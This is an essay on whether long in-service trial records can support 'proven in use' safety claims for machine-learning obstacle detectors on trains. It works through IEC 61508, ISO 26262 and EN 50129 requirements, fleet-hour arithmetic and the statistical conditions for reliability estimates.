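# Longitudinal testing and proven-in-use arguments in safety cases for machine-learning driving systems

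## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

Before a railway or road authority lets a machine take over a safety-critical job, engineers have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. For a conventional signalling computer, the argument relies on how carefully engineers specified and checked the program. Machine learning provides less of this evidence, because the system's behaviour comes from training data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Some rail and road engineers therefore propose to rely on long observation. They would train the system in extreme conditions, run it in service under a human driver, and accept it once its record is good enough to call it "proven in use".

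Erskine and Milburn (2019) set out a rail version of this plan in *Digital Train Control*. Both worked at GHD, an engineering consultancy, and wrote the paper for a rail safety conference in Perth. The plan takes up only about one of the paper's 24 pages, but it is a good place to start because they also wrote down the two questions they could not answer.

### The job the machine would take over

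Rail engineers classify automation by which jobs the staff keep. Their scale, the Grades of Automation (GoA), comes from IEC 62290-1, an urban railway standard now in its third edition (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2025). At GoA1 a driver controls the train, and an automatic protection system steps in if the train exceeds its speed or movement limits. At GoA2 the train accelerates, brakes and stops by itself while a driver watches the line. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) describes the two higher grades. At GoA3 there is no driver, but an attendant stays on board to handle doors and emergencies. At GoA4 the train carries no staff.

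Metros reached GoA4 long ago, largely by keeping everything else off the track. Open lines have level crossings, animals, trespassers and fallen trees, and up to GoA2 the driver looks out for them. Erskine and Milburn call a system automatic if it follows pre-defined rules using information the railway supplies, and autonomous if it has to perceive its surroundings and decide what to do, sometimes with no rule that fits. In *safe.trAIn*, a Siemens talk about a German research project on driverless regional trains, Zeller (2025) assumed that only machine learning can currently handle obstacle detection.

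Erskine and Milburn would limit what the learned part can do. An independent protection system, built to the strictest reliability grade, would supervise every command. The AI could impose a tighter limit on the train and later lift a limit it had imposed, but it could never allow extra speed or distance. The design is sensible and reduces what the safety case has to cover, but it doesn't protect against a missed obstacle. The protection system has no information about a tree on the track, so if the detector fails to report the tree, the train continues at a permitted speed.

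### Why they turned to observation

The rail standards were developed around deterministic systems, whose output an engineer can predict from the inputs. Even for these systems, nobody really calculates how often complex software will fail. Erskine and Milburn explain that such software has too many unknowns, so the industry relies on a rigorous development process instead. The process is stricter for more dangerous functions, on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs) with SIL 4 at the top.

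A rigorous process depends on a specification. With a learned system, the training set takes the place of the specification, and Erskine and Milburn accept that it will never be complete, since nobody can define every aspect of the environment in advance. The British rule book for train drivers, which they cite, illustrates the scale of the problem. It runs to 948 pages even though it assumes everyday knowledge, such as what a cow is. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) make the same point about machine learning in general in *The Safety of Autonomy*, writing that developers give the system examples of a task and so never directly define its objectives.

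The other half of the problem is predicting what learned systems will do. Erskine and Milburn call these systems non-deterministic, meaning that engineers cannot predict the output from the specified inputs. They found no formal technique for forecasting how such a system will behave. For this point they rely on Johnson (2018), who doubted in *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment* that engineers can put probabilities on accidents when a system trained on old data meets new situations.

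Erskine and Milburn also give a third, weaker reason. They read IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, as advising against AI above SIL 1. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the relevant entry concerns AI used for fault correction, where software reacts to a fault in the control system. An obstacle detector is an ordinary function of the train and does not correct faults. (Erskine and Milburn mention the fault-correction wording later in their paper but omit it from the introduction.) So the standard does not ban AI in general. It does require a predictable system, and Braband and Schäbe suggest meeting that requirement statistically, by treating the learned part's errors as random failures and counting them toward the number of dangerous failures that the SIL permits, which still requires finding out how often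 the errors happen.

### The three phases

The plan starts with static training, in which engineers assemble a training set for one function and train the system in rapid cycles in simulation, under deliberately extreme operating conditions.

Dynamic training comes next. Engineers move the trained model to a real but non-operational setting where little can go wrong, such as a test track, and again push it to extremes.

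Once there is "sufficient confidence" in the system, a phrase the paper does not define precisely, it goes onto trains in ordinary service under a responsible driver. Longitudinal testing takes place during this stage, called supervised operation. Engineers observe the same system repeatedly over a long period, so that it meets more events and they can record its responses. Many trains carry the system at once, and the railway pools their hours to reach a total in the millions. Erskine and Milburn expect progress to depend on the number of trains, the complexity of the lines and the breadth of events encountered.

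Under the proposal, the phase ends when the railway can make a compelling argument that it has reduced the risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test from safety law that weighs further risk reduction against its cost and difficulty. The railway can then declare the system proven in use.

They report that developers had already turned almost universally to long field trials in place of predictive analysis, and they call the trials a "convenient extension" of the proven-in-use idea that rail engineers already had. They endorse the method only mildly, saying that longitudinal testing "has limitations, but has been used so far".

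### Testing, claiming and keeping the case current

In their introduction, Erskine and Milburn put all of this into one sentence, in which longitudinal testing serves "to develop an inductive long-term dynamic safety case", with "proven in use" in brackets after it. That sentence combines an activity (longitudinal testing), a document (the safety case) and a conclusion (that the system is proven in use), and a lot of confusion follows if the three are not kept separate.

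Longitudinal testing is an activity that produces only a record. A railway can test a detector for years and still have no claim worth making, because the detector missed too many obstacles or never encountered any.

Proven in use is the status a component has when assessors accept its documented service history as evidence that it is fit for a safety function. The standards attach conditions to this status. The reasoning is inductive, so premises such as a million hours without a collision make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. Wagner and Carlan (2024) observe in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety arguments are usually inductive. They add that the premises of such an argument can be false, or can be true and still give too little confidence in the conclusion. An operating record can have either problem. The railway may have failed to log some of the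 misses, or it may have logged everything correctly over too few hours.

A dynamic safety case is one that its owners routinely revise during service as new operating evidence arrives. It can be a document, but is now more often a database. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) develops the idea with an example from aviation. A traditional safety case is static, and engineers write it at design time to get a system approved. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that having to change the argument after operation begins means it was invalid from the start. A dynamic case can rest on simulation and design evidence on the first day of service, when it contains hardly any operating hours. A proven-in-use claim can also be part of a static case.

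The two also conflict a little. A proven-in-use claim relies on the history of one particular system, whereas people keep a dynamic case because they expect the system or its environment to change. Erskine and Milburn call their last phase "longitudinal testing and training", and they would like trains to learn from the pooled experience of the fleet, as they say Tesla's cars do. The system at the end of the trial may therefore differ from the one that logged the early hours. They recommend occasional retesting in case the system develops "bad habits", but they don't say whether the hours already logged would still count.

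### A detector on 500 trains

Suppose a railway fits a learned obstacle detector to 500 trains, and each train runs 5,000 hours a year, or a little under 14 hours a day. Together they run 2.5 million hours a year, which would take a single train running day and night about 285 years.

A dangerous failure is one that could lead to harm if nothing else prevented it. Here, the main example is the detector missing an obstacle. Lifting a speed restriction while the obstacle is still there would be another. A false alarm mostly causes delay. During the trial a driver is also watching, so a miss does not necessarily lead to a collision, but it still counts as a dangerous failure.

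Each SIL corresponds to a range of tolerable hazard rates per hour and per function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, lists the ranges. The right-hand column below multiplies them by the fleet's yearly hours.

| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Events per year across the 500 trains |
|---|---|---|
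| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 to 25 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 to 2.5 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 to 0.25 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.0025 to 0.025 |

At SIL 4, the whole fleet could therefore have one such event every 40 to 400 years. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of the Copenhagen metro, where control of the speed profile is a SIL 4 function and door management is SIL 3. They contrast SIL failure rates with the 80 to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The gap is real, but the two measures are not directly comparable, because accuracy is the share of right answers per image or per object and a SIL is defined by failures per hour.

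To convert between a miss rate per encounter and a miss rate per hour, you need to know how often the detector encounters an obstacle. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so Zeller's project set its target per encounter and allowed the system to miss 1% of them. If, for illustration, each of the 500 trains meets one obstacle a year, the 2.5 million hours contain 500 real tests of the detector. A 1% miss rate then means five misses a year, or two per million hours, which is numerically in the SIL 1 row. The track is clear for nearly all of those 2.5 million hours, so they provide more evidence about false alarms than about misses.

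### The two open questions

Erskine and Milburn ask how anyone will know when there has been enough trial running to show that software failures are at an acceptable level, and when the system has encountered enough variety to cover the situations it could face in the real world. In 2019 they knew of no standard in rail, road or any other relevant industry for deciding either question.

How much evidence is needed depends partly on what level of safety counts as acceptable. One estimate is that the public would want AI driving to be about a hundred times safer than the average driver. It is attributed to research from the autonomous car industry, but no study is named, and I would not put much weight on it. Zeller's team aimed for "overall as good as driver", which is where their 1% comes from. A railway needs a far longer record to demonstrate a hundredfold improvement than to demonstrate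 parity, so the choice of target matters at least as much as the size of the fleet.

Two more terms describe variety. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a driving system is designed to operate in. DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* gives railways a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues use a simple example from a factory, where a model inspects photographs of welds. Its ODD allows the image to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and the part to be shifted by up to 5 millimetres. A railway's list of conditions would be much longer and much harder to complete. The operational profile is the set of situations a system actually encounters in use and how often each occurs.

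An ODD can include conditions that rarely occur in the profile. If the detector's ODD covers falling snow, and snow falls during one hour in a thousand, 2,500 of the fleet's 2.5 million hours a year are snowy. At the rate assumed above, one obstacle per 5,000 hours, the fleet can expect to meet 0.5 obstacles in snow per year. Running more trains on the same lines would raise that number slowly, but would provide no data on situations that never occur there.

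Railways have not got past this point since 2019. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, a survey from October 2026, finds no standardized certification pathway for deep learning models on railways, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that the industry still keeps AI out of safety-critical functions such as obstacle detection. Trials are under way. Gurnik and colleagues describe EDITA, a converted Czech railcar with obstacle sensors, and a campaign to test it in early 2026 on a regional line of about 20 kilometres with several unprotected level crossings. The campaign is meant to check that the functions work and that parts from different suppliers fit together, which is reasonable with one vehicle. It would not work as a longitudinal test, because at 5,000 hours a year EDITA would need 500 years to match the hours the fleet runs in one, and it would cover only the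 same few crossings.

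## What the safety standards require before a system counts as proven in use

A railway should check the rules for a proven-in-use claim before it starts counting operating hours, because it can't recover data it didn't record. Erskine and Milburn take the term "proven in use" from EN 50126, the general European standard on railway reliability and safety. The most detailed conditions are in IEC 61508 and the documents derived from it.

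### An exemption for familiar components

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the usual case, in which a plant's staff know an instrument well but nobody has assessed it against IEC 61508. The owner may still use it in a safety function if its history is good enough. Engineers call this route 2S, according to *The Math Behind Proven in Use* from the chipmaker Analog Devices. On the ordinary route, 1S, they develop the component to the standard from the start.

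A help page from the automation company Omron reproduces IEC's own guidance from 2005. Together with the Association's list of minimum evidence, it comes down to four main conditions:

- The item is the same one that built up the history. For software, Risknowlogy's *Use of Trusted and Verified Software Elements* spells this out as the same version or build, configuration, interfaces and options.
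- The old and new conditions of use are the same or sufficiently close. If they differ at all, the owner must show by analysis and testing that undiscovered design faults are still unlikely enough for the SIL.
- The owner has a formal system for recording failures, which separates safe failures from dangerous ones.
- The recorded hours of use are enough to support the claimed failure rate statistically.

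Assessors must also consider how complex and new the design is, and how serious the consequences of a failure would be. All three factors count against a learned obstacle detector. A good operating history also doesn't exempt the hardware from its usual analysis. Engineers must still calculate how often parts will fail at random, respect the limits on system architecture and show what the system does when it detects a fault.

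The end user keeps overall responsibility even after handing the assessment to a supplier, so here the railway is responsible for the claim. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2013) proposed that every year independent auditors certify a company's failure recording and return. The company would report every failure and every change to an independent assessor, and would withdraw the system if the safety case no longer held and nothing else could assure its safety.

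### Tighter rules for software

For proven-in-use claims about software, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 refers engineers to conditions in Part 2, which excludes software. IEC addressed this in 2016 with TS 61508-3-1, which allows such claims for pre-existing software only in SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions. If a railway's hazard analysis puts obstacle detection at SIL 3, the railway cannot use this specification to make a proven-in-use claim for the detection software, however long its operating record.

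At those two levels, engineers must document that the software has run with every combination of input data, execution sequence and timing that they claim for the new use. Those combinations must have occurred with the same relative frequency as they will in the new use. The hardware and the pattern of demands must also be identical.

This is a long but finite job for a controller that reads a few switches, but even a tiny camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values. IEC suggests dividing the inputs mathematically into groups, and a detector's engineers would have to do so. They might define a group such as "adult on the track, 200 metres away, at dusk, in rain". Grouping helps only if the software treats all the images in a group alike, and nobody can establish that by reading a neural network's code. IEC also warns that software can meet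 these conditions and still not be deterministic, because hidden internal states can change its response to identical inputs.

Specialists doubted that companies could meet the statistical requirements even for ordinary software. Thomas was answering Peter Ladkin, a safety engineer in Bielefeld, who reported a general feeling that the data requirements were overwhelming and said most people he had discussed them with thought it implausible that companies would have good enough data even for SIL 2. Analog Devices puts the requirement for SIL 2 at 30 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence, which would take the fleet of 500 trains from the previous section 12 years to collect.

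The rules may well change during those 12 years. IEC lists a stability date of 2027 for the specification, when the committee will reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw it, or turn it into a full standard. The committee originally wrote the text to go into a future revision of IEC 61508-3.

### The automotive version

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Each safety goal has an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Clause 14 of Part 8 contains the proven-in-use rules, which require counting observable incidents. These are failures that the manufacturer learns of, that the component caused, and that could have violated a safety goal.

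The required service time comes from a formula:

service hours = mean time to failure × χ²(CL; 2f + 2) ÷ 2

Here f is the number of incidents, CL is the confidence level, and χ² is a value from the chi-squared distribution, found in standard statistical tables. ISO requires 70% confidence. With no incidents, χ² is 2.41, so the fleet's total operating time must be about 1.2 times the target mean time to failure. The last column below applies this calculation to the 500 trains, for comparison only.

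| Level | Permitted incident rate per hour | Service hours with no incident | Years for 500 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | below 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 4.8 |
| ASIL B | below 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 48 |
| ASIL C | below 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 48 |
| ASIL D | below 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 480 |

One incident roughly doubles the required hours. The 70% confidence level also makes the test fairly lenient. A component whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would complete the required hours without an incident three times in ten. At the 95% level in IEC 61508, it would do so one time in twenty, which is why the same rate of 10⁻⁷ requires 30 million hours at 95% but only 12 million at 70%.

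For a detector, the standard's scope is a bigger problem than the confidence level. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), the guideline to the first edition, limited the standard to malfunctions and excluded the nominal performance of electronic systems. If the camera and processor work perfectly and the software runs exactly as its developers built it, but the network misclassifies a person in a grey coat as part of a wall, nothing has malfunctioned. A manufacturer could arguably leave that miss out of the count and still have a clean record under clause 14. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that come from the limits of what a system can perceive.

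### The rail standards after the 2026 revision

In May 2026, CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, published a new edition of EN 50129, the standard for safety-related signalling electronics (*Railway Application*, 2026). Conflicting national standards can stay in force until 31 May 2029. CENELEC lists significant changes on qualification tests, tools, cybersecurity, insulation and the lowest integrity grade, but none on AI or the rules for reusing existing products. It added requirements on reuse in the previous edition, which the Dutch standards body, NEN, published as *Railway applications* (2018). The new edition still builds on the 2017 edition of EN 50126.

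Clause 6.2 of EN 50129 governs pre-existing items. CENELEC's 2024 draft had separate requirements for complete systems and for equipment, and a detector bought as a unit would presumably count as equipment. European railways also want to recognise each other's approvals, which the standard supports for generic products and generic types of application but not for a single specific application. A good record on one line could therefore help get the detector accepted as a product, but the next line would still need its own safety case.

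A railway that complies with the EN standards does not have to be evaluated again under the general IEC 61508 series. The SIL 2 ceiling comes from an IEC document, so it does not seem to bind railway projects automatically. An assessor judging a learned detector may well apply the ceiling anyway, because no rail rules address such systems.

Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, found no guidance on machine learning in EN 50126, EN 50128 or EN 50129, and concluded that this prevents railways from certifying autonomous train control under them. They also repeat Erskine and Milburn's claim that the standards forbid AI above SIL 1. That claim rests on a misread entry, as the previous section explained, but their main point doesn't depend on it. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a talk for the International Union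 of Railways, attributed the difficulty to the software standard, EN 50128 (now EN 50716), which requires every part of the software to match a detailed specification. Nobody can write that specification for a trained network, because nobody knows in advance what algorithm it will use.

### What the newer AI documents do with field evidence

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, uses field evidence mainly to check the safety case. Its safety performance indicators are quantities measured in service, with thresholds tied to the safety case's claims. If a detector's miss rate crosses its threshold, the operator knows that a claim is wrong. UL 4600 does not set a number of hours after which a system passes.

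Haxthausen and colleagues applied the standard to a hypothetical autonomous train. For the parts that classify images, they wanted a documented, version-controlled test set large enough to cover the whole operational design domain. For the module that watches the platform, this means testing adults, children, disabled people, animals and baggage trolleys evenly. Such a test set deliberately includes rare cases, whereas the IEC specification requires past use to match the frequencies of future use, so a record that satisfies it will contain very little data on them.

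ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers automated driving, and both deal with monitoring after release. A joint ISO and IEC technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469 (2024), gives guidance but sets no requirements. In a critique of that report, Ladkin calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical uses.

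### The obstacle detector, condition by condition

Suppose the 500 trains have run for one year under Erskine and Milburn's plan, and the log shows no missed obstacles. The table checks the detector against the conditions in IEC 61508 and its software specification.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Function is SIL 1 or 2 | Arguable | It depends on the hazard analysis for the line and on what other protection exists. |
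| Same item throughout | Failed | The plan has the fleet learning during the trial, so the software changes. A frozen version would pass. |
| Identical hardware | Met | The railway can fit one design of camera and processor to every train. |
| Firmware and manufacturing records | Met | Rail suppliers can keep these as they do for other equipment. |
| Written description of the function | Arguable | Engineers can specify "report any person within 600 metres", but they cannot describe everything a person might look like. |
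| Sufficiently similar conditions of use | Arguable | The lines are the same, but one year contains one winter, and the trial had a driver on board. |
| Dangerous failures documented | Arguable | The log may not contain the misses. |
| All input combinations documented, at the right frequency | Failed | This is impossible for individual images and arguable at best for groups of images. |
| Enough exposure | Failed | The fleet has 2.5 million of the 30 million hours for SIL 2, and has met about 500 obstacles. |

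Running the system for longer would increase exposure and cover more winters. Freezing the software would solve the identity problem, but the railway would give up the learning that Erskine and Milburn consider an advantage of the plan. The railway would also have to decide what to do after a serious miss. Analog Devices reports that some engineers consider any design failure unacceptable and would correct it and reset the count to zero.

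A failure record is more likely to include a detector's false alarms than its misses. A false alarm makes the train brake, which everyone notices. If the detector misses someone, the driver may brake or the person may step off the track in time, and the log then shows an uneventful trip unless somebody investigates. Analog Devices includes failures hidden by redundancy among the known weaknesses of service histories, and in this trial the driver is the redundancy. A clean log might therefore mean that the detector is good or that the recording is poor. To tell which, the railway needs an independent check, such as a second sensor or staff who review the video.

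### Making the claim smaller

Given these verdicts, it makes sense to reduce what the operating record must prove. Erskine and Milburn's design does this for part of the driving task by having a conventional train protection system supervise the AI.

Suppose a train has permission to run at 100 km/h for the next 3 kilometres. If the AI commands 140 km/h, the protection system holds the train to 100. If the AI would drive the train past the end of the 3 kilometres, the protection system brakes. The protection system is rated SIL 4 and supported by conventional evidence, so the railway doesn't need a proven-in-use claim for the AI to cover overspeed or passing a movement limit.

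If the detector misses a person on the track 600 metres ahead, only the driver can prevent a collision, as with the fallen tree in the previous section. The architecture removes a large part of the safety case, but detecting people on the track is the reason for having a detector, and the safety case must still claim as much about that hazard as before.

Haxthausen and colleagues draw the same boundary, then try to reduce what remains. Their obstacle detector has two channels, one using hand-written image processing and the other a neural network, and a simple voting function compares the results. If the channels disagree for too long, the train makes an emergency stop. They treat the channels as statistically independent, so they multiply the failure probabilities. If each channel missed 1% of obstacles, both would miss only one obstacle in 10,000.

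That figure is probably too optimistic. The channels use different methods but look at the same scene, and someone in dark clothes at night is hard for both to detect. The voting function also cannot wait long for a disagreement to settle, since a train at 100 km/h covers 600 metres in under 22 seconds. Even with this design, they limit autonomous operation to freight trains, metros and trams, because they found evidence for reliable obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. The second channel has another benefit, which they don't discuss. Every disagreement is logged, so staff can investigate it and find some of the misses that an ordinary log leaves out.

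Henon's proposal goes further and tries to take the neural network out of the safety argument, so that the network would need no service record. The network marks its estimate of where the clear track runs in a camera image. A conventional safety controller then uses a second camera to check that there are two parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart along that path, and works out how far they extend. In the proof of concept, developers trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulator game and got about 90% accuracy. That would be far too low for a safety function, but here a wrong answer should fail the check and cause only a delay.

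The safety argument then depends on the premise that only clear track can look like two parallel lines at that spacing. This premise is a much better subject for argument than the inside of a neural network, because engineers can examine it directly and look for exceptions. They would quickly find some; for example, a person lying lengthways between the rails could leave both rails in view.

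## Whether a non-deterministic system can have a usable operating record

An operating record only supports a forecast if the system keeps failing at a stable rate. Erskine and Milburn call AI non-deterministic, which might seem to rule that out. They use the word because engineers teach these systems instead of programming them, and because the systems keep learning. Johnson (2016), in *Techniques for Supporting the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, a coursework brief for students in Glasgow, also had learning in mind, since the software's behaviour may change as it adapts. But engineers use the same word for several different things, and they affect an operating record very differently:

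- **Internal randomness:** a fixed system makes random choices as it runs, so the same image can produce different outputs.
- **Sensitivity:** a fixed system always gives the same output for the same image, but a tiny change to the image can change the output completely.
- **Learning in service:** the system's internal settings change while it is in use.
- **Retraining:** engineers replace the system with a new version trained on different data.

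A trained network has almost no internal randomness once its weights are frozen. It produces the same output from the same image every time, apart from small rounding differences when a parallel processor adds numbers in a different order.

### Randomness inside a fixed system

Let x be a situation in which the detector meets an obstacle, such as an adult on the track at dusk in rain. P(x) is the share of encounters that are of this kind, and q(x) is the probability that the detector misses the obstacle in that situation. The overall miss rate per encounter is the sum over all situations:

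p = Σ P(x) q(x)

Suppose 90% of encounters happen in clear weather, where the detector misses 0.2% of obstacles. Another 9% happen in fog, where it misses 5%, and 1% in falling snow, where it misses 30%. The overall miss rate is then 0.18% + 0.45% + 0.30%, or 0.93%.

If each encounter is a fresh draw from the same mix of situations, each has the same probability p of a miss, whatever happened in the others. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Bernoulli process, and the usual example is repeated tosses of one biased coin. The number of misses in n encounters follows the binomial law:

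probability of exactly k misses = n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The calculation works for any values of q(x) between 0 and 1. If the situations are described in enough detail, a deterministic detector is the special case in which every q(x) is 0 or 1.

A deterministic detector that always misses the same 1% of situations has a 0.7% chance of a clean record over 500 encounters. So does a random detector that has a 1% chance of missing any obstacle. Their misses are equally easy to count, and an assessor couldn't tell the detectors apart from the counts. But the random detector's failures are harder to diagnose. If engineers replay the images from a miss, the deterministic detector fails again and they can look for the cause, while the random detector will probably pass.

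### Sensitivity to small changes

The formula also holds when the detector is sensitive to small changes in its input. Even if q(x) jumps from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical images, the sum gives the right miss rate. But engineers can no longer reason from one situation to a similar one. A bridge that carries 100 tonnes will also carry 90, but a detector that finds a track worker 200 metres away may miss the same worker at 210 metres with the sun a little lower. Researchers have repeatedly made image classifiers change their answers by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

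Ordinary software has a version of this problem. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on evaluating software, describes "sharp choice points" at which a program's behaviour changes abruptly. When programmers write a rule such as "brake if the speed exceeds 80 km/h", a tester can find it in the code and try 79, 80 and 81, but nobody can list the boundaries of a neural network, which run through the set of all possible images.

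This makes a single success weak evidence about the situation in which it happened. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* that a credible safety argument will probably have to show that a vehicle passed each type of test because it operates safely, and not by chance. A railway could check this by replaying a recorded encounter with a worker under small changes in brightness, distance and angle. If the detector finds the worker in 999 of 1,000 variations, the original success was probably not luck. If it finds the worker in only 600, the log entry for that day makes the detector look much more reliable in that situation than it is.

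### Learning in service and retraining

The formula has a single q(x) for each situation, so it assumes that the system does not change. Retraining breaks that assumption. Suppose engineers release a new version of the detector every month, and the 500 trains record 500 encounters and no misses in a year. If the detector had not changed, this record would exclude a miss rate above 0.6% with 95% confidence. But the version now in service has only about 42 of those encounters, which exclude miss rates above about 7% at the same confidence.

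The true figure is probably better than that, because consecutive versions have a lot in common. But the railway would need a separate argument that the new version is at least as good as the old one, because retraining can make a network worse at something it used to do well.

Learning in service is harder to handle, because there are no release dates at which to divide the record. If every train learned separately, the fleet would become 500 slightly different detectors, each with about one encounter a year. Erskine and Milburn would avoid this by having the trains learn together, but a year's total would still mix January's detector with December's. The encounters would also stop being independent trials, since a miss in March may change how the detector behaves in April.

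The 61508 Association's *AI and Functional Safety* (2024) describes a pipeline where an AI learns the normal limits of flow, pressure and temperature and adapts as they drift. The Association warns that this adaptation directly affects the measures used for a safety system, such as its demand rate. If the learned limits widen as the pipeline ages, for example, the system will raise fewer alarms, so the number of alarms in the first year will be a poor guide to the number in the fifth.

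*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) models crashes and deaths as Bernoulli processes, but accepts that the model would probably not apply if the learned parts changed during testing. Crash rates per mile appeared constant over time, but the paper does not consider this enough evidence to assume that they are.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a later journal paper on the same problem, suggests that a car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while its learned parts change, if conventional safety subsystems make the whole car fail much less often than those parts would alone. This argument works quite well for overspeed in Erskine and Milburn's design, whichever version of the AI is running, but not for failing to detect a person on the track. For that hazard, the railway needs to keep the detector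 unchanged while collecting the operating record.

### What Ladkin and Littlewood require

Freezing the detector is necessary but not sufficient. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out what else has to be true. They wrote the paper to replace an annex of IEC 61508 that they considered sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating history and read off a SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood say this generally won't work, because the history doesn't meet three conditions:

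- The failures must form a Bernoulli process, or its continuous-time equivalent, a Poisson process. In both, the probability of failure stays constant and does not depend on what happened earlier.
- Failure detection must be perfect, with no missed failures and no false ones. This includes failures that some other fault has masked.
- The distribution of inputs in future use must be identical to the distribution in the record.

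A Bernoulli process suits the detector better, with each encounter as one trial. But the detector compares successive images to follow a moving object, and this memory could make one trial depend on the last. Ladkin and Littlewood deal with a similar case, a controller that stores past temperatures to calculate how fast a vessel is heating. They split it into one part that calculates this rate and another that reacts when the rate is too high. The reacting part has no memory, so its successes and failures can form a Bernoulli process.

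The railway can do something similar by treating everything the cameras record during one encounter as a single long input, provided the software returns to the same starting state before the next encounter. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calls independence reasonable when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset in between. The railway meets the first condition, with one obstacle per 5,000 hours. The paper adds that independence is still an assumption, which an assessor may doubt.

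Ladkin and Littlewood also require the program to be deterministic, which seems to exclude internal randomness, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on this condition. An engineer can treat the random number as another input, so that it and the image together fully determine the output. The trials stay independent as long as each encounter gets a fresh random number from the same distribution. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin 2015), a conference paper from later that year, omits determinism from its closing list of conditions and instead requires the time to the next failure to be independent of the program's history.

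Information left over from earlier runs is a more serious problem. In an example Ladkin takes from the engineer Bernd Sieker, the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random-number generator, so one run can affect the next. Ladkin thinks there are plausible ways to fix this, but only if someone notices the problem.

Unnoticed failures can badly distort the result. Suppose the detector misses 1% of obstacles, but staff find out about only one miss in five. The miss rate estimated from the log will then be about 0.2%, and the chance of having no misses in the log after 500 encounters rises from 0.7% to 37%.

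Ladkin announced the paper on a mailing list, where Jones (2015) replied under the same title, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, that the guidance wasn't useful. Jones thought engineers should find out how their data is distributed and then apply the analysis that fits. This is good advice for a component that fails every week. But if a detector has failed once or never, almost any distribution fits the data, so the railway has to justify its model by explaining how the detector and the line work.

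### Does "identical" really mean identical?

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that similar inputs are not enough. In their example, technicians use a particular combination of inputs to put software into a maintenance mode, where it routinely fails to do its normal job. The supplier will usually leave maintenance sessions out of the operating history because they seem irrelevant to normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces the same combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though all the other inputs match the history exactly.

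Another of their examples involves a condition that nobody had thought to record. A developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals in a product, and assured assessors that it had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. GPS had presumably been available for every hour in its record. A learned detector could have similar dependencies. If it recognised track workers mainly by their orange clothing, for instance, its record would look excellent until someone walked onto the line in a grey coat.

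So the condition has a real purpose, but Ladkin applies it very strictly. In one case, a client has 100 million failure-free hours with an operating system and wants to use it for a SIL 3 function. Ladkin treats everything that the system receives between start-up and shutdown as one input. Such a sequence will almost never occur twice, and Ladkin concludes that the future would have to contain exactly the same set of sequences as the past, which is implausible. (The annex to IEC 61508 recommends the method particularly for operating systems.)

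This standard would rule out a usable record for any camera system, because no two journeys produce the same images. The argument seems to rest on a confusion between a sample and the distribution it comes from. A pollster who interviews 1,000 voters can say something about an election even though those 1,000 people are not the whole electorate. The railway needs future situations to come from the same mix as past ones.

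The formula for p also gives a limit on how much harm a small change in the mix can do. Suppose a share δ of encounters moves from familiar situations to other ones, while the detector stays the same. In the worst case it caught every obstacle in the old situations and misses every one in the new, so the miss rate rises by δ:

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + δ

If 0.5% of encounters differ from the record, a detector with a recorded miss rate of 1% will miss at most 1.5%. A railway could accept that uncertainty or set a stricter target to allow for it. But SIL 4 requires a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. To use the same bound, the railway would have to show that fewer than one hour in 100 million differs from the record, which nobody could do.

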